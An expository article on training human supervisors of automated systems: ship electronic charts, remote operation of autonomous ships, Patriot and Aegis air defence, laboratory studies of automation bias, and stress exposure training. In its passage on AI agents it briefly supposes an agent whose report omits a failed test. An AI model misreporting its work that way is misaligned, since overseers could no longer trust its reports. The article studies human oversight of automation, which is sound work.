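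Familiarisation fills the gap. The Nautical Institute's *Industry Recommendations for ECDIS Familiarisation* explains that IMO rules cover generic training and familiarisation, but do not use the term "type specific" training. In *ECDIS familiarisation*, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) says officers should learn, among other things, how to set the safety values on their own system, recognise its alarms and malfunctions, and change over to the backup.

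AMSA doesn't accept familiarisation in which one crew member simply teaches another, because it says such unstructured teaching leaves gaps, especially in functions people seldom use. But its inspectors ask only for documents proving generic training and don't expect to see an approved certificate for the particular model, so an officer may never have been examined on the equipment he is required to be familiar with.

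Investigators have repeatedly found officers using ECDIS badly. In 2013 the tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank, a well-charted shoal in the Dover Strait. According to Offshore Energy, this was the third grounding in which the MAIB had identified misuse of ECDIS as one of the causes. The coastguard had a system and procedure for warning ships that approached the bank, but the coastguard officer operating it was unqualified, unsupervised and distracted, and gave no warning. Training the ship's crew could not have fixed the coastguard's staffing.

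The cargo ship Kaami ran on to rocks off the west coast of Scotland at 1.41 a.m. on 23 March 2020. AMSA's *Maritime safety awareness bulletin issue 14* reports that the investigation found the mandatory generic and equipment-specific ECDIS training inadequate. AMSA has also detained ships because their officers did not know how to operate ECDIS, and it believes these cases indicate a wider training problem.

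However, the recommendations in the MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) are mostly about matters other than training. The MAIB recommended that the ship's operator review how many watchkeepers its vessels carry, to reduce fatigue, and improve its guidance on ECDIS and on lookouts. It also recommended better internal audits of navigation. An officer may miss a danger on the display because he has chosen the wrong safety contour, but he may also miss it because he is tired, even if he understands the display perfectly well. The investigation found fault with training, but its recommendations suggest that a better course on its own would have left important risks in place.

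Accident investigations are also limited because they examine only ships that have got into trouble. The MAIB and its Danish counterpart, the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB), therefore studied whether ordinary crews used ECDIS in the same way. According to the MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, researchers interviewed 155 users and made observations on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018.

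The users agreed that seeing the ship's position in real time made navigation much safer. But in a joint statement published with the DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), the heads of the two agencies said that most of the automatic warnings were hard to use and not precise enough for pilotage waters, such as the approaches to a port. The warnings produced so many false alarms that most operators disabled or ignored them. Many officers also had a limited understanding of the system and used only as much of it as they felt they needed.

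These findings shift some of the blame from the officers to the equipment. Teaching officers to set a safety contour will help those who don't know how, but it will not help much if the correct setting produces a false alarm every few minutes in a narrow channel, because they then have a good reason to switch the alarm off. The two agency heads also blamed limited data on the depth of the sea, which training cannot supply. Without better charts and more useful alarms, officers may complete a compulsory course and still silence the warnings.

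Even so, training can make a difference. *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 working seafarers, found that most respondents thought ECDIS improved safety, but it also identified insufficient training and inconsistent use of safety settings as concerns. System crashes were another recurring problem. The survey relied on self-reports, so it shows where seafarers feel unprepared but not how well they would perform in a test. The joint study also relied heavily on interviews, and it did not measure how much a better course would reduce groundings.

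David Appleton, a professional and technical officer at the seafarers' union Nautilus, responded to the joint study by calling on the industry to reconsider what training emphasises. He argues in the Nautilus Federation's *ECDIS shortcomings outlined in key MAIB and DMAIB report* that seafarers need adequate training in equipment they will use every day of their careers.

The underlying international standards are also being rewritten. They are set out in the STCW convention, which covers seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. *IMO Meeting Report* (Williams, 2025) reports that a review completed in February 2025 identified more than 500 gaps in the convention and its code. The rewrite also matters for autonomous ships, because the IMO uses the convention as the minimum standard for people who will supervise them from shore.

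### Supervising a ship from shore

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first code for ships that can operate with varying degrees of independence from people. A remote operator at a shore centre may run some or all of such a ship's functions. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

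Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), remote operators should have at least the qualifications that STCW requires. They should then complete additional training in remote operations and demonstrate their knowledge and proficiency in an evaluation. When they join a ship's team, they should become familiar with the ship's equipment and procedures and with their own emergency duties. Crew members on board and operators on shore should practise responding to emergencies and system failures together.

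These provisions go further than the ECDIS rules in asking people to demonstrate competence in the new task. They also cover supervision directly. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that crew on board and on shore should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify decisions it initiates, and override it. An evaluation that tested all of this would measure whether an operator can both steer and supervise the ship.

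Under the code, the centre should also give a remote operator enough time and information to understand the situation before he takes over a watch. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in up to half an hour early for the same purpose. A planned change of watch can leave time for this, but a sudden failure may not, so the code also calls for designers to give the ship a predefined state that it can enter when it can no longer operate within its limits.

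The chapter on training leaves open the most important details, which are the course length, the pass mark and how often the evaluation must be repeated. National authorities could set these very differently, and a country that wanted to attract shipowners might choose the easiest test.

Staffing is similarly flexible. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), which contains the same code, requires a centre to have a separate staffing document for every ship it operates. If the company adds a second ship after its operators were approved for one, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. This is a useful safeguard because an operator who can supervise one ship may miss something while dealing with another, so a certificate earned with a single ship would no longer be strong evidence that he can do his actual job.

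Another provision could weaken skills in the longer run. It lets national authorities count work in a shore centre as equivalent to time at sea when an officer renews his certificate. This makes sense for officers who now work on shore, but it also means they could keep a seafarer's qualification without recent experience of handling a ship from its bridge. The first remote operators will probably have years of such experience, while their successors may have very little.

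Some authorities have begun to add detail that the code leaves out. In June 2025 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) published a pilot framework for training and certifying remote operators, the *RO Certification Framework* (MCA, 2025). It sets minimum entry requirements and leads to a generic certificate of proficiency. This is a step towards a common standard, but a generic certificate may have the same problem as generic ECDIS training if shore centres use very different equipment.

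The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has taken an approach closer to the nuclear one, starting with an analysis of the work. Its proposed model for shore centres draws on 38 task analyses and identifies monitoring, direct control, emergency response and planning as the core tasks. It also defines five roles and sets out competence tables and course modules. If examiners used such an analysis to write performance tests, an operator monitoring three ships might have to notice that one had lost engine power and take control of it before it drifted into a shipping lane.

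### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both detect aircraft and missiles by radar and can guide interceptors to shoot them down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the two services use the two systems. The comparison is useful because the systems are so similar. Operators of either one can identify a target themselves or let the system do it. They can also approve each launch or let the system fire automatically unless somebody stops it.

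In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that operators would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. This is reasonable if the target is a missile, but it gives operators less chance to notice when the system has misclassified an aircraft.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement and did so even though the target was misidentified. These were commission errors of the kind described earlier.

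Kahn and colleagues report criticism that the Army's air defence training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to doubt it. One researcher they quote argued that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automatic. A drill can make a crew faster at confirming a launch, but it will not teach them when to refuse unless it includes friendly targets that the system classifies as hostile.

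Training was only part of the explanation. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded that several human and technical failures had combined. It considered the displays, software, operating philosophy and protocols badly suited to the mission. Even a sceptical operator needs independent information to check an identification against, and enough time to use it. Crews would have needed a system that provided both, as well as training in better judgement.

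The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify a target with Aegis, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. If an aircraft did not reply to the electronic query, the manual advised getting as many air units as possible on to the contact. It also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume the aircraft was an enemy. A crew could therefore doubt the equipment and still shoot at a friendly or civilian aircraft.

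In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's Aegis system had identified it correctly. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people can misread a machine even when trained to be sceptical of it. This is plausible, but the 1991 manual cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988.

The comparison shows that the services supervised nearly the same machine in different ways, but it does not establish that the Navy's training was better. Aegis involves more people in the decision, so any advantage could come from staffing rather than training, and the two systems were used in combat under different conditions.

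The Defense Department's common policy on training for such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive requires the military to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are trained in the weapons' capabilities and the doctrine for using them, and to review that training periodically. Operators and commanders should understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to interfere with it.

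The directive also requires designs that let trained operators readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements address several of the problems that appeared in 2003. But the directive does not prescribe a common examination, and each service still develops its own training. For a Patriot crew, a test comparable to the nuclear operator's would include a friendly aircraft that the system labels as an enemy missile, with a time limit for stopping the launch.

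## Practising with a machine that fails

An instructor who wants a Patriot crew to expect misidentified aircraft can include some in the crew's simulator sessions, or can tell the crew that the system sometimes misidentifies aircraft. Practice requires a simulator, an instructor and a scenario for every kind of error, so formal curricula would have little reason to include it if a few minutes' warning worked as well.

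Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared the two in a series of laboratory experiments. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the experiment that tested practice with missed alarms.

### Two missed alarms

The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which normally kept the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set ranges automatically. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A decision aid then raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the steps for dealing with the fault. The student carried out the steps and ordered a repair, which took 60 seconds and worked only if the diagnosis was right.

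Students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could see from the computer's log what each student had looked at. The students also had to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so checking competed with other work.

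All the students first had a four-hour session on finding and managing faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told everyone that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid then handled all ten faults correctly for about half the students (the warned group). For the rest (the experienced group), it raised no alarm for two of the ten.

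The researchers had students record every fault they noticed, and gave them feedback on their detection after each 20-minute practice run. This feedback is important because someone who overlooks a missed alarm sees a quiet screen and may conclude that the machine is working perfectly. They learn nothing from the failure until somebody points it out.

The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

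At the first missed alarm, 80% of the warned group and 18.2% of the experienced group made an omission error, meaning that they did not register the problem before a reading passed its outer limit. If practice had made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. But the groups were very small. The percentages correspond to eight of ten people and two of 11, so two of the 23 students are missing from the count.

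The experienced group, who had already met missed alarms, may have been better at detection because they checked the gauges more. The log shows that they opened about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid showed nothing wrong, while the warned group opened about 14. However, the students who caught the first missed alarm and those who overlooked it did not differ significantly in how much they had been checking, so the experiment doesn't establish that more checking produced the better detection.

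At the second missed alarm, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. An omission error was made by 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the experienced group. By then the warned students had also encountered a missed alarm, during the test, and they had apparently learned as much from that one failure as the others had from two in training.

This supports the view that experience works where a warning does not, but it also narrows the benefit of the training, because the warned students learned the same lesson a little over an hour later, after making a mistake. The mistake did no harm in a simulated spacecraft, but in a reactor or on an approach to a runway, the first missed alarm may cause an accident. It therefore matters a great deal whether the supervisor first experiences one in a simulator.

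Practice with missed alarms did not help the students with the last fault. In all, 17 of the 23 students (about 74%) followed the false diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. These commission errors were almost equally common in both groups.

### The verification score

To find out why, the researchers measured how thoroughly each student checked the aid's diagnoses. For every fault, they listed the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering the repair.

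Suppose the aid reports a leaking oxygen valve and five readings are relevant to that diagnosis. A student who opens three of them scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If she also opens the temperature graph four times, her score stays at 0.6, because temperature is not relevant to an oxygen leak. A student who orders the repair without opening any of the five scores 0, and one who opens all five scores 1.

Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, both groups averaged about 0.6. The experienced students watched the gauges more closely than the warned students while the aid was reporting no fault, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully.

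The score did distinguish the students who later made a commission error from those who avoided it. On the earlier faults, when the aid was right, the 17 who followed the false diagnosis had averaged 0.49, and the six who rejected it had averaged 0.89. An instructor can therefore measure students' habits while the aid is working and get a fair indication of how they will respond when it fails.

A high score doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise a false diagnosis, because it counts the readings they opened and doesn't measure how they interpreted them. About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it.

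*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) investigated this puzzle with a revised version of the same simulation. In the first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. These students spent no longer on figures that contradicted the aid than on figures that agreed with it, while students who caught the error slowed down when the figures did not fit. The researchers suspected that the others were going through the checks they had learned but no longer paying attention to the results.

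They tested this in a second experiment by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Four had, but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

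An examiner who only counted checks would have passed the four who looked at the gauge without taking in what it showed. The FAA inspectors who listened for callouts had the same problem. A better test is to stop the exercise and ask the trainee what the gauge showed, and the only special equipment this needs is a simulator that can pause.

A falling score can also make students look more complacent than they are. As the first experiment in 2012 went on, students stopped opening readings that were relevant but not essential, but still opened more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort. An instructor who counted every relevant reading would have marked these students down for becoming more efficient, so instructors need to choose carefully which readings count towards the score.

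The same students were less thorough when checking took more effort. For simple faults, they checked nearly everything essential. To confirm the most complex faults, they also had to adjust the controls and watch what happened, and they often skipped that step, particularly when their aid carried out repairs automatically. Practice with simple failures alone would therefore miss the cases where people are most tempted to accept the machine's answer.

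### Why wrong advice needs its own practice

In a companion experiment by the Berlin group, the aid gave some students false diagnoses during practice, while the others were only warned that it might fail. Bahner and colleagues report that the students who had met false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than the warned students, but did not watch the gauges any more closely while the aid was silent. In the earlier experiment, missed alarms had taught students to distrust the aid's silence, but this did not carry over to its diagnoses.

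This makes sense because the two kinds of checking happen at different moments of the job, so practising one gives no practice in the other. To catch a missed alarm, the supervisor has to keep looking at the gauges throughout the shift, even when nothing has happened. Catching a false diagnosis means pausing after an alarm, when the supervisor is in a hurry to act, and comparing the machine's explanation with the readings.

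The students also had good reason to trust the diagnosis more than the alarm. In the experienced group's training, the alarm had failed for two faults in ten and the diagnosis had never been wrong. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to trust each part of a machine as much as it deserves. The training was at fault because it had not shown the students that the diagnosis could also be wrong.

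The separation may not hold for every machine. Bahner and colleagues note that it contrasts with a 1996 finding by the psychologists Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray that distrust of one function spreads to others. Distrust did not spread in either Berlin experiment, so it's safer to assume that a course needs a separate kind of failure for each function than that one kind is enough.

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. For a ship's electronic chart, one exercise would have the alarm stay silent as the ship approaches a shoal, and another would have the display show the ship in the wrong place. A Patriot crew would need to practise with missiles that the system fails to detect as well as aircraft that it misidentifies. Each function the designers add requires more training, even though some people hope that more automation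 will reduce it.

Such a list is harder to draw up for AI agents. The aid in the Berlin experiments had two functions and failed in two ways, but an agent that plans a task, writes code and reports on its own work can fail at each stage. How hard a failure is to catch also depends on the task, as the programming experiment showed. If experience with agents' failures is as specific to the kind of failure as it was with the life-support aid, a trainee who has learned to find mistakes in billing code may not be much better at noticing that an agent's report leaves out a failed test. The Berlin experiments don't show whether this is so, because their aid made the same few kinds of error throughout.

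### Nine errors against two

The companion experiment showed that false diagnoses in training improve checking. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives better evidence on whether they also reduce commission errors. It had 88 engineering students and an aid that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults by hand, according to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). Anyone who later accepted a wrong diagnosis had therefore already shown that they could diagnose faults without the aid.

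The researchers warned all the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to always cross-check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row and ended with a wrong one. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 accepted that last diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both together |
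|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

One early failure cut the rate of commission errors from about 20% (nine errors) to 4.5% (two). The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but with only 11 errors in all, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers had also expected students to become more careless the longer the aid worked properly, but the number of correct diagnoses it gave made no significant difference. With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of that kind.

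After the early failure, students' trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not slacken as trust returned. Among the students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The more careful students did not take measurably longer to decide.

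In this experiment, a single early failure left people somewhat more thorough and no slower, and they came to trust the aid again. This is reassuring because Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would destroy trust, and a supervisor who distrusts a machine might make needless checks or ignore good advice. Frequent failures might have a different effect.

None of this shows that warnings are useless. Everybody in both the missed-alarm experiment and the one with 88 students received a warning, so the researchers could only compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience. The warning may have helped all the students to some extent, and in the larger experiment, 35 of the 44 who had only a warning rejected the wrong diagnosis.

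The overall error rates also varied widely, although the simulations were nearly the same. About 74% of students followed the false diagnosis in the missed-alarm experiment, while 20% did so in the larger one even without an earlier failure. Neither figure is a sensible estimate for a real control room. Comparisons between groups within each experiment are more trustworthy, because those students did the same task under the same conditions.

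### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results appear to contradict a well-known 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". An employer who took this literally could decide not to pay for training.

The statement is correct if preventing automation bias means eliminating it. After practising with missed alarms, 18.2% of students still overlooked the next one. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid give a false diagnosis, two accepted another. No training in these experiments eliminated errors across the whole group, and a designer would be wrong to rely on a trained supervisor to catch every failure.

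If the claim means that training makes no difference, the evidence is against it. Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors at the first failure, and experience of a false diagnosis reduced commission errors. Manzey evidently doesn't hold that view either. He took part in the Berlin experiments, and in 2012 he and his colleagues cited the 2010 review to support their suggestion that operator training should take account of how experience with failures helps to prevent automation bias.

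The review's other claim, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, is easier to accept. Simple practice with a reliable machine consists mostly of watching it get things right. Manzey and colleagues describe how this can become a cycle in which the machine gives good advice, the user checks a little less, nothing goes wrong, and the user checks less again. Hours of such practice could make someone faster at operating the machine but worse at supervising it. This is a reason for a curriculum to specify which failures trainees must experience, as well as how many hours they must complete.

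Teaching people directly about automation bias may also help. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on automation bias and the resulting errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

One explanation is that a machine's recommendation can remind trained people of what they learned and prompt them to check, whereas a missed alarm gives them no such reminder. If so, classroom teaching would be a reasonable, inexpensive defence against wrong advice, and practice with silent failures would be the better defence against missed alarms. But the lesson would have to be more than a brief warning, because the Berlin students had been told to cross-check the aid and 17 of 23 still followed its false diagnosis.

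Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the automation had not announced, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Organisations often add a second person as a safeguard, but this result suggests that the second person may trust the same machine. The FAA also asks for divided roles and agreed challenges. The experiment is a reason to train and test these procedures rather than assume that a second person will catch what the first misses.

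### How far the results carry

The main weakness of this evidence is that much of it comes from one research group, one simulation and small numbers of students. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. But the students had little at stake and only a few hours' experience of the machine. Professionals might do better because they know the work, or worse because years with a reliable machine have made them confident in it. Trials with doctors, discussed in a later section, are a more direct test.

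The aid also failed far more often than machines do in most real work. It missed two of ten faults in the experienced group's training and failed on three of 14 in the test. A student who had just seen it fail had good reason to expect it to fail again. A supervisor whose machine fails once in several years has much less reason to expect a failure, and may think the failures seen in training happen only in simulators.

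The delay between training and testing was also short. In the missed-alarm experiment, students trained and took the test on the same day, and in the experiment with 88 students, the early failure and the last one were at most about two hours apart. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which develop over months or years at work had to develop within hours in their laboratory.

In another experiment, participants trained with an aid that was reliable, tended to misdiagnose faults or tended to miss them. A week later, they worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with missed faults encountered a false diagnosis, which fits the Berlin finding that experiencing one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. The groups also trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but these differences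 disappeared during the test.

A week is still much shorter than the six months to a year between sessions for airline captains and reactor operators. These experiments give regulators good reason to include machine failures in those sessions, but they don't show how often supervisors need to practise with them.

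## Training for surprise and time pressure

The Berlin students' decision aid failed in a laboratory, where a mistake harmed nobody. A supervisor at work may face the same failure with alarms sounding, colleagues asking questions and a minute left to act. People who check a machine well in calm conditions may stop checking under pressure, so some professions train people to handle the pressure as well as the failure.

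### What pressure does to checking

People under stress take in less of what is around them. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, call this narrowing of attention one of the better established findings in stress research. They add that stressed people search less for information, react more slowly to signals at the edge of their attention, and are partly distracted by worrying about how they are coping.

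In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet approaching Miami noticed that a landing gear light had not come on. Over the next four minutes they became so preoccupied with the light that they stopped monitoring the rest of the flight, and they flew into the Everglades. This narrow focus is especially dangerous in a supervisor, who has to notice problems even when no alarm has sounded.

Stress also weakens colleagues' checks on each other. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which three-person teams made decisions under normal or high stress. Members of the high-stress teams were less likely to see the task as shared, and teams with a weaker sense of sharing the task performed worse. A crew that relies on one person to challenge another may therefore lose that check when it most needs it, much as some airlines found with callouts.

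Dropping some checks can help when time is short. In another experiment they describe, researchers trained people to decide quickly, considering few alternatives and reviewing them only briefly. This worked better than a methodical strategy on a realistic task with little time and ambiguous data. A supervisor who tries to compare every reading in 20 seconds may run out of time before acting. An instructor can prepare for this by deciding in advance which one or two checks a supervisor must make however little time is left.

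### AI advice against the clock

Experiments with AI only partly support the idea that people accept more wrong advice as time runs short. People might be expected to do this because accepting the machine's answer, which is already on the screen, is easier than taking the time to check it.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate to consult. They made 280 AI-assisted estimates under time pressure and 280 without it. The study scored how closely they followed the AI, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a small difference that could be chance. The experts' confidence hardly changed.

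*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which apparently analyses the same 560 estimates, looked at whether the AI moved experts' estimates across an important threshold, 25% tumour cells. It did so 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 commission errors made up about 7% of all estimates, and the rate was about the same with and without time pressure. However, the wrong estimates appeared to be further from the truth under pressure. An examiner who counted only how often people accepted wrong advice would have concluded that the time limit did no harm.

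The 7% also understates how easily the AI misled the experts. An expert could make this kind of error only if his first estimate was on the right side of the line and the AI's was on the wrong side, but the 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found a clearer effect. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. A time limit made them less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, and less likely to change a wrong answer when the AI was right. The time limit seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers think stress led people to rely on the AI more, but heavier reliance alone would have made them switch to good advice more often.

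Other participants stood to lose money for poor performance. They spent 40% longer on the first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, yet they used the advice slightly less well and were less accurate overall. Raising the stakes alone, in training or at work, may make people slower without making them better at checking.

Earlier studies also conflict on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) cites one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. One possible explanation is that reading advice takes time, so a hurried person may ignore advice that is slow to use and accept advice that is quick.

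It may also matter whether people see the AI's answer before giving their own. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) set out to test whether time pressure increases overreliance when the AI's answer appears first. The researchers did not necessarily expect an increase when people had to answer before seeing the advice, because answering first slows people down and had reduced overreliance in earlier work. If they are right, a course could teach supervisors to commit to a rough answer before looking at the machine's, as pilots do when they predict which way the aircraft will turn.

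### The Vincennes and the Navy's research

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from a nearby airport and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Reading its altitude twice, a few seconds apart, could have shown whether it was climbing or descending. People under pressure easily skip a check like this, even though it takes only seconds.

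A year earlier, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Johnston and Paris, two Navy researchers, write that these incidents led to a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Because one crew had wrongly fired and the other had wrongly held fire, training that only made crews quicker to shoot, or only slower, would have made one of these mistakes more likely.

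The Human Behavior Podcast's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston* describes TADMUS as a six-year programme to improve human performance and the design of combat systems. Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando built a simulator of a ship's combat information centre, where sailors identify aircraft and decide what to do about them. The researchers tested training mainly on teams of three and five people, and new displays on the ship's commanding officer and the officer who directs its weapons. They later set out to combine the training and the displays for a whole air-defence team.

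Johnston and Paris report that several kinds of training improved performance, including team leader training, critical thinking training and stress exposure training. The last is a general method that other professions can adapt.

### Three phases of stress exposure training

Driskell and Johnston divide the method into information, skill practice, and practice under gradually increasing stress. For example, a course using this method might teach sailors to check whether an unknown aircraft is climbing or descending.

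In the information phase, the instructor explains how stress will feel, what is likely to happen and what the sailors can do about it. He tells them that a pounding heart is normal, because people who don't expect it may waste attention wondering what is wrong with them. He warns that radio chatter will make it easy to forget the altitude, and suggests saying the figure aloud. In an experiment with a computer-based decision task, people given this kind of information made fewer errors under high stress than people given only general instructions, and were less anxious and more confident.

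The sailors then practise the altitude check in quiet conditions until it is almost automatic. Driskell and Johnston report on soldiers who kept practising how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun after they had first mastered it. Eight weeks later, these soldiers made 65% fewer errors than a control group. But repeating one response many times can make people persist with it when it is wrong, and critics of the Patriot training thought crews had drilled the wrong thing. The sailors should therefore drill the altitude check and not the decision to fire.

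They also need to check altitudes while answering the radio. Practicing two tasks separately, even extensively, does not seem to help people do them together, so trainees should practice tasks together if they will have to do them together at work.

In the final phase, the sailors start with one aircraft and plenty of time. The instructor then adds more aircraft, noise and interruptions, and gives them less time. If he began with the hardest version, they might fail without learning the skill, and Driskell and Johnston say stress training works only if trainees experience some success. But he still has to include the pressure, because in one experiment they cite, people who had practised making decisions in normal conditions got better at making them in those conditions but not under time pressure.

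An instructor cannot predict exactly which stresses a crew will face, so Driskell and Johnston tested whether the benefits of stress training carry over to new stresses and tasks. In one experiment, people trained with either noise or time pressure and then worked under the other. In a second, trainees switched to a task they had not practised under stress. The benefits lasted in both experiments, which suggests that people can learn a general skill of staying focused. This does not mean that they also acquire the technical knowledge a new task needs.

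### How large the benefit is

Stress exposure training is adapted from stress inoculation training, which therapists developed in the 1970s to treat phobias. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies of the older method, with 1,837 participants. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the training correlated at 0.51 with lower anxiety about the task, 0.37 with lower overall anxiety at the time, and 0.30 with better performance.

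Making people calmer was therefore easier than making them better at the task. Instructors who ask trainees after a course whether they feel ready for an emergency will probably overestimate how much it helped them. The performance result is also less certain than the others because it rests on only 11 comparisons, just one of them from outside a laboratory.

Saunders and colleagues found that physically practising the skills improved performance much more than imagining them, with correlations of 0.48 for physical practice and 0.16 for imagining. Additional sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance. Training in larger groups improved performance less, and their formula predicts no benefit in a class of 15. That number is unreliable because it rests on so few comparisons, but the result supports training crews rather than lecturing to a full classroom.

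*Pressure training for performance domains*, a later meta-analysis by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, covered people who practised physical or technical skills under simulated pressure in sport and in fields such as law enforcement. After removing one outlying study, they found that the training improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 1.12. The correlation of 0.30 in the older analysis corresponds to about 0.62 standard deviations, so the two results are close. A benefit of this size would move an average performer to roughly the 75th percentile of an untrained group.

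Both analyses mostly cover tasks unlike supervising a machine. Many of the older studies dealt with anxiety about speeches and tests, and practising football penalties doesn't involve noticing when a computer is wrong. The analyses support practising under pressure, but give only a rough idea of how much it would help a reactor operator or a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis.

### Surprise, startle and the annual check

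Surprise, startle and time pressure often occur together, but they are different problems. Kinney (2018) defines the startle reflex as an automatic bodily response to a sudden, acute stimulus. Surprise comes from finding that events do not match one's expectations. Time pressure means having less time than the task normally takes.

Startle, surprise and time pressure can each occur without the others. A bang may startle a pilot who knows at once that it was only a locker door. An instrument that drifts silently to a wrong value will surprise him when he notices it, but not startle him. An engine failure he expects leaves him only seconds to act, but gives him little reason to be startled or surprised.

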